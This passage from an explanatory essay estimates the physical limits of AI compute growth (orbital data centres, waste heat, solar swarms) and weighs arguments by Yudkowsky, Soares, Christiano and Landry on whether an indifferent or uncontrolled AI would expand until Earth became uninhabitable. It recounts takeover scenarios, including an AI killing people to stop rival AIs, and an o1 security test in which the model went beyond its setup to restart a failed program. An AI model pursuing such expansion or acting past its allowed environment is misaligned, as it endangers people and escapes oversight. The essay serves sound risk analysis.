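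Carbon dioxide from the launches would be a smaller problem. If each Starship burns about 1,100 tonnes of methane, keeping the 1 TW fleet in orbit would emit 0.1 to 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around 3 to 5 percent of what the same fleet would emit running on gas. But 7 to 12 million tonnes of old satellites would also re-enter each year, several hundred times the mass of the meteoroids that burn up naturally. SpaceX says it will design its satellites to burn up completely, which protects people from falling debris but leaves all the metal in the air.

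Collisions mostly threaten other spacecraft, including weather satellites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026), Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to reject Starmind, citing the risks of collisions and failed disposal. SpaceX has promised to test satellites in low orbits before raising them. The FCC accepted the company's debris plan only for altitudes below 600 kilometres, but four of the six planned groups of orbits are higher. Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham warns that a failure rate of even 1 percent could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit each year.

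Astronomers also object to the light. Marcy calculates that a 5 GW data centre with panels 4 kilometres on a side would look almost as wide as the Moon and outshine every star. AI1 is only about 75 metres across, so his figures don't apply to Starmind, whose satellites would be far fainter but far more numerous.

Some of the heat from computers in low orbit would still reach the Earth. The Earth fills up to a third of a satellite's view there, and a fifth to a quarter of the heat from panels facing the Sun would reach it. The panels have to shed both the sunlight they don't convert and the energy the computers use, about 3.6 watts of heat per watt of electricity. The Earth would therefore receive 0.7 to 1 watt for each watt the fleet used, about as much as solar panels on a bright desert would add. This is negligible in the 1 TW case. In the 1,000 TW case, the added heat could reach 1.9 W/m²,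 enough to warm the planet by as much as 1.5 °C, although the upper atmosphere would absorb part of it and send it back to space. A very large fleet would have to orbit much farther away.

Beaming the power down to computers on the ground would still heat the Earth, because every watt delivered would end up as new heat there. Delivering 1,000 TW this way would warm the planet by at least 1.6 °C. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) argues that sending data down is also safer and more efficient than sending megawatts of power.

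Moving the smaller fleet to orbit would therefore do little for the biosphere. It would avoid 25,000 to 100,000 square kilometres of solar farms, an area of land the world could spare, but it would cause high-altitude pollution that nobody has measured on this scale.

### A swarm of collectors around the Sun

According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX called its network the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use its star's full power. The Sun emits 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, and a million AI1 satellites would use less than a millionth of a billionth of that. Capturing most of the Sun's power would take a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun.

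Forethought estimates that such a swarm could raise chip production to roughly a billion times what solar power on Earth allows. A billion times Forethought's 60,000 TW ceiling for the Earth is 6 × 10²⁵ watts, about 16 percent of the Sun's output, which leaves ample room for losses.

Collectors covering a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have an area of about 4.2 × 10²² square metres. At 1 kilogram per square metre, their mass would be about an eighth of Mercury's. Growing from 1 TW to the Sun's full output takes about 48 doublings, or 48 years at one doubling a year. That pace would require factories in space that can build more factories, which do not exist.

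The Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is d, the distance from the Sun, and the Earth blocks a disc whose radius is its own, R:

share = πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6,371 km ÷ (2 × 149.6 million km))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives the Earth's share of the Sun's output as 4.5 parts in ten billion, a calculation it credits to a language model. That share is about 175,000 TW, including the light that the Earth reflects.

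Collectors orbiting closer to the Sun than the Earth does would block some of this light. If they were evenly spread and covered 1 percent of the sphere, the Earth would lose about 1 percent of its sunlight, or 2.4 W/m² of absorbed energy. That would eventually cool the planet by about 1.9 °C if the swarm sent its waste heat away from the Earth. If the swarm radiated the heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would still receive about as much energy as before, but part of it would arrive as infrared, which plants can't use. A swarm that covered the whole sphere would end photosynthesis on Earth even if the planet stayed warm.

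The swarm would have to give up very little sunlight to spare the Earth, though more than the 4.5 parts in ten billion that the Earth receives. Light reaches the Earth from the Sun's whole disc, so a swarm at Mercury's distance would have to leave a gap about 860,000 kilometres wide, which is 14 millionths of the sphere. The gap would also have to follow the Earth. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, so collectors would keep drifting into the gap, and each would have to turn edge-on as it passed. The Earth would keep its daylight only as long as an AI, or whoever else controlled the swarm, chose to keep steering the collectors.

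## Step 9: Would anything make the expansion stop?

Physics allows a fleet of AI computers to grow so large that its heat, or the solar farms that power it, would ruin much of the biosphere. But the fleet will only get that large if something keeps adding to it. People might keep building because AI is profitable and their rivals are building too. An AI that controls its own factories might keep building because the computers are useful to it and its goals don't include protecting living things. Or machines might spread without a plan, as weeds do, because those whose side effects make conditions better for machines become more common.

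### People who keep buying

Cost is the most basic limit on human demand. A fleet that draws 1 TW on average needs about 2 TW, or 2,000 GW, of data-centre capacity. The IEA's projections imply a price of $33 billion per gigawatt, so that capacity would cost about $66 trillion. If the equipment lasted ten years on average, that would be $6.6 trillion a year, or about 6 percent of the world's economic output. People might pay that if AI did a large part of their work.

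By the same calculation, the 1,000 TW case would cost more than 50 times world output. If people kept spending 6 percent of output on AI computers and the price per watt didn't fall, the economy would have to become a thousand times larger than in the 1 TW case to reach 1,000 TW. At 3 percent growth a year, that would take more than 230 years. Factories that run without human labour could shorten this enormously, so cost strongly limits the expansion only as long as people do most of the work.

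Expensive electricity doesn't slow data centres much. An H100's electricity costs about a tenth as much as the chip, so doubling the price of power adds only 9 percent to the combined bill. Higher power prices affect households more. In PJM, the largest US grid region, the price paid to power plants for being available at peak times rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for the following year, and growing demand from data centres was a major cause. Higher household bills then turn voters against new data centres.

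Local opposition works mainly through permits and grid connections. Texas paused grid approvals in 2026, and in February 2026 New York legislators proposed a pause of at least three years on permits for new data centres. Such measures can delay a project for a long time, but developers can often go elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and many developers moved across the strait to Johor, where residents were protesting over water by 2026. A pause on grid connections also gives developers a reason to build their own, less efficient gas plants.

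Climate law can limit the carbon from a growing fleet of data centres. The European Union caps the total emissions of its power plants and large factories and lowers the cap every year. If a new data centre there uses power from a gas plant, the plant has to buy emission permits that somebody else could have used. This raises the price of permits, but total emissions stay under the cap. The United States has no national carbon price, and China's trading scheme has mostly limited emissions per unit of output, which lets the total rise as output grows.

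No climate law limits the total waste heat a country releases. A government could close every coal and gas plant and still let a reactor-powered fleet grow until its heat warmed the planet by several degrees. Only an international limit would work, because the heat spreads everywhere. Data centres would be fairly easy to monitor, since satellites can already track construction at the largest sites. A limit would still be hard to achieve, because each operator keeps all the income from its own computers but bears only a small share of the warming, and a country that limits its fleet alone may fall behind its rivals in industry or weapons.

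Such an agreement might also come too late. A reactor-powered fleet of 100 TW would eventually warm the planet by about half a degree, and one of 1,000 TW by almost five. Growing from the first size to the second takes only 3.3 doublings, or about 15 years at the 2025 growth rate of data centres, which is less than the 23 years between the first UN climate treaty in 1992 and the Paris Agreement. If the fleet doubled every year, governments would have a little over three years, and much of the warming would appear only afterwards because the oceans warm slowly.

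Human demand could therefore plausibly produce a 1 TW fleet, and its carbon emissions could become a real problem if climate laws are weak. A 1,000 TW fleet would require both automated factories and a long failure to agree on limits.

### An AI that doesn't care

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known argument that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would expand regardless of what people wanted. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares said that people would "die as a side effect" of an AI using the world's resources for its own ends.

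The argument has four premises:

1. More energy, matter and computing help with almost any goal, so an AI will seek them whatever else it is trying to do.
2. The Earth is the nearest place to get them.
3. Leaving the Earth fit for life costs the AI something.
4. The AI gives no weight to living things for their own sake.

One objection to the first premise is that an AI might be satisfied with a modest amount. Yudkowsky answers in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that if OpenAI's AI escaped into the woods with a 1-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also cites a computer-security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and made it output the answer. Yudkowsky thinks companies will keep training for such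 persistence because it solves hard problems. The example is good evidence of persistence at a set task, but o1 stopped once it had the answer, and an AI that covers the planet with computers would have to keep going.

Being useful to an AI may not be enough to protect people. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical, so it would have no reason to keep the people. Another page, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, notes that a chess program paired with a human now plays worse than the program alone.

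Trade doesn't solve this either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that this result assumes both parties continue to exist. Cars didn't make horses' work worthless, but for many horses it was no longer worth the price of their hay. An AI would have to compare what people could make with the Earth's sunlight to what it could make with the same sunlight.

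In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI would also have a reason to kill people deliberately, since humans who had built one superintelligence might build a second, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever. The likelihood of this can't be estimated from energy use, because the harm would be intended.

### How quickly the Earth could become uninhabitable

*The Problem*, an overview from MIRI, uses the phrase "infrastructure proliferation" for the side effects of an AI's construction projects. It says that waste products and heat from rapidly multiplying machinery could easily make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

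We can check the heat part of that claim. For the planet to warm quickly, the upper ocean has to warm too. Heating the top 70 metres by 6 °C takes about 6 × 10²³ joules. To supply that in three months, machines would have to release about 80,000 TW, roughly 4,000 times the rate at which people use energy today, and more to make up for heat that escapes to space or into deeper water. They would first have to grow to that size, which would take 12 doublings from today's human energy use. That would take 12 years if the machines doubled once a year, or about six months if they doubled every 16 days.

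A few months is therefore possible only if the machinery copies itself in days or less. In the book's scenario, according to The Spectator's review, an AI called Sable builds tiny fusion generators that copy themselves every hour, solar cells darken the sky, crops fail and the oceans boil. Bacteria copy themselves even faster, so such speeds are possible in principle, but nobody knows how to build a machine that copies itself that fast and also generates fusion power. Darkening the sky would kill crops much sooner than the heat would, because plants need light every day.

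### What boiling the oceans would gain

People who write about superintelligence often use "boiling the oceans" as shorthand for unlimited expansion on Earth. Heating all seawater to 100 °C and turning it into steam would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. Doing this in a year would take 120 million TW, a thousand times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. All proven fossil fuel reserves contain about a hundred-thousandth of the energy needed. Fusing all the deuterium in seawater would release over 4,000 times the energy needed, so the oceans could be boiled, but only with fusion on an enormous scale. Life would be in serious trouble long before the oceans boiled, at a few thousand terawatts of heat.

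An AI that wanted most of the Sun's energy would have to move into space eventually, so using up the Earth would only give it a faster start. Suppose that ignoring habitability lets its industry on Earth grow k times larger, and that it can then launch k times as many factories into space. If the factories double in number every D years in both places, the doubling formula from Step 3 gives the head start:

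time saved = D × log₂(k)

If an AI lets its industry grow to 10,000 TW instead of stopping at 100 TW, k is 100 and it saves 6.6 doublings. That is almost seven years if the factories double once a year, about three and a half months if they double every 16 days, and a week if they double daily. Guesses about the gain range from days to several years because the people guessing have different doubling times in mind. The real gain is probably smaller than the model's estimate, since an AI could start launching factories before its industry on Earth reached full size.

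Soares suggests that an AI might care about even a short delay because the universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. But the share lost each year is only about one part in five billion. An AI delayed by seven years would lose a little over a billionth of everything it could ever reach, and one delayed by a month would lose about one part in 60 billion.

Burning the biosphere for fuel would gain even less. The whole biosphere contains only about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days. Soares recalled, without rechecking, that a square metre of living things holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, which is about right for land. Soares replies that the AI can take both the Sun's energy and the biosphere's. That is correct for a completely indifferent AI, provided that gathering the plants takes less energy than they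 contain.

### Whether a tiny cost protects the Earth

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the main case against Soares in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Because the AI would lose so little by sparing people, he argued, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would determine whether it did.

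A trillionth of humanity's yearly output is only about $100, and people already give far more than that to protect wild animals and places they will never see. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that an AI trained on human writing would care less than that. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent, and thought climate damage from rapid industrialisation was a more plausible cause than a swarm of collectors around the Sun.

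In his view, the greatest danger comes from competition among AI systems. A week hardly matters to an AI without rivals, but if industry doubles every day, an AI that gains a week on its rivals by wrecking the Earth becomes a hundred times larger than they are, which could win it a war. Soares doesn't expect long contests of this kind, because he thinks one AI would quickly gain a decisive lead.

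Yudkowsky answers that an AI would still give something up by leaving the Earth its sunlight, even if the amount is small. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is like $77 out of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault wouldn't send a stranger $77 unless he wanted to, even though he could easily afford it. The comparison shows that being rich doesn't make an agent generous, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who expects an AI to have some small preference about people.

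According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, industrial expansion kills people by default if keeping them alive takes more resources than the AI is motivated to give up. The physical estimates suggest that it would take around a billionth of the AI's resources or less, as long as the AI isn't fighting a rival. The remaining disagreement is about whether the AI would be motivated to give up that much.

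*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might leave an AI with about as much concern for us as we would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Even if we took control of the sea, most of us wouldn't want to exterminate the octopuses.

Soares and Yudkowsky think such slight concern would probably be directed at the wrong thing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI with millions of small preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". Its other preferences would distort this one. It might alter people to suit its taste, run copies of their brains on computers, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. Soares has said he thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something like humans, but he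 counts replacing people with an improved imitation as killing them.

These examples show that slight concern could go wrong in many ways, but not how often it would. An AI that cared slightly about humans could also keep them all alive in sealed habitats while the forests and oceans died outside. Yudkowsky points out that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 GW for everyone alive. Even if an AI wasted nine-tenths of the energy in making food, it could feed everyone on 8 TW. Concern for humans would save the biosphere only if the AI also cared about other living things, or about people's wish to live among them.

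### Machines that spread without a plan

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, argues that a friendly AI would also destroy the biosphere in the end. Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have tried to make his argument easier to follow. They call it substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a thing is made of. As *Substrate Needs Convergence* summarises it, machine systems that can maintain themselves will evolve toward expanding, and this will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. The argument doesn't depend on what any AI is trying to do. It has four premises:

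1. The machines are self-sufficient. They run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that make their own replacement parts.
2. Their parts and software keep changing, and no control system can predict or correct all the side effects those changes have on the surroundings.
3. Some of the side effects help the parts that cause them to last longer or to get copied. Those parts become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.
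4. The conditions that suit machines are toxic to organic life.

Suppose a change to a factory's software lets slightly more waste heat or acid escape and makes the factory cheaper to run. The factory produces more parts, other factories copy its software, and the leak spreads. A safety system would stop the change if it detected the problem, so only the changes it missed would spread. Ellen argues that, over time, error correction itself selects for harmful changes that are hard to detect.

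There is some evidence for the fourth premise. Between 2018 and 2020, Microsoft ran servers on the seabed in a sealed steel capsule filled with dry nitrogen, and the servers failed only an eighth as often as similar ones on land. Oxygen and moisture, which most life needs, corrode electronics, so machines would do better without them. But sealing a building is far easier than removing the oxygen from the whole atmosphere, so selection would favour sealing. Heat also fits the premise poorly. Making chips takes very high temperatures, but running them is easier in the cold, so a hotter planet would be worse for computers.

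Critics have mostly attacked the claim that the outcome is inevitable. One accepts that machines' physical needs would exert real pressure, but doubts that this pressure must overcome every opposing force. He points out that people can resist tempting behaviour for generations, as Hindus in India have by refusing to eat cows, and suggests that an AI civilisation might have a similar taboo against pollution. Ellen replies that cows and people need almost the same environment, and that a few thousand years is a short time for evolution. He adds that nearly every machine would have to keep the taboo, since a few that broke it could go on multiplying.

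Another objection is that evolution needs variation, and engineers can make copying errors as rare as they like. Suppose a system stores three copies of its software and follows the majority. If each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of an error, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in 10¹⁸. Ellen answers that this works for flipped bits but not for complicated faults, such as a flaw in what an AI has learned or an unexpected interaction between factories. Three copies don't help if all of them have learned the same mistake. This is a good reply, since an AI that keeps learning has to change. But it shows only that some errors will get through, not that they will together kill all life on Earth.

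Selection also needs a population. The defenders argue that a single AI's parts could form one, like the cells of a body, which can turn into cancers that multiply at the body's expense. But this comparison partly undercuts Ellen's claim that a system controls a smaller share of its own effects as it becomes more complex. Whales have about a thousand times as many cells as people, and bowhead whales can live for 200 years, so a large body can keep its parts under control for a long time. Ellen's best answer is that the whale's defences evolved because they protect the whale. Nothing would select for machine defences that protect people instead, so somebody would have to design them and make them last.

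Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years. He and Ellen expect it to be much faster than biological evolution because machines can copy software instantly and produce new hardware in days or months, and because the first self-sufficient machines would start with abilities that people had already built. These reasons don't imply a particular number of years. Going from today's data centres to 1,000 TW in 500 years would take growth of only 2 percent a year, which makes the timescale physically easy to meet but also hard to test. Five centuries would also give a friendly superintelligence a long time to notice the danger and restrain its machines, move them off the planet or shut itself down.

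Ellen doubts that it could move them. Machines might do well elsewhere in the solar system, he says, but a population doesn't decide to leave a place all at once, any more than an invasive species in Australia does. Some machines would stay because the Earth already has factories, water and rich ores. This is convincing if nobody is in charge. If one AI can inspect every factory and remove the ones that break its rules, the machines that stay behind can't simply multiply. The argument then depends, again, on whether the inspections would keep working for centuries.

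The weakest step in the argument is from "some side effects escape control" to "the escaping effects become lethal". Landry and his colleagues would have to show that selection favours harmful effects more strongly than any possible system can suppress them, and they haven't measured or calculated the strength of the selection or of the suppression. Substrate-needs convergence describes a real danger for machines that nobody supervises, but it doesn't establish that supervision must fail.

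### Which premises evidence can test

Experiments and measurements can test some of these premises directly. Others concern what people or AI systems would choose.

| Premise | Kind | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated factories can double in days or weeks | Physical | How long a set of factories takes to build a full copy of itself, including chips |
| Sparing the Earth costs an expanding AI about a billionth of its resources | Mostly physical | How fast factories can grow in space compared with on Earth |
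| Machines do best in conditions that kill life | Physical | Failure rates in dry, airless, hot or cold surroundings, and the cost of sealing machines in |
| Harmful changes escape correction and spread | Partly physical | Whether software and parts drift in automated factories that learn and repair themselves |
| Governments would limit a profitable fleet | Motives | Whether limits survive when rivals refuse them |
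| An AI would care less about life than the cost of sparing it | Motives | How AI systems treat living things when they have real power to do otherwise |

The last of these is the hardest to test in time. Most of today's AI systems are helpful most of the time, but Soares argues that this is little evidence either way, because an AI that cares about people would look the same in training as one with different aims that happen to coincide with people's. He compares this to early humans, who ate well because they liked sweet and fatty food. An observer couldn't have told whether they wanted health or flavour until their descendants invented junk food, which provides flavour without the health.
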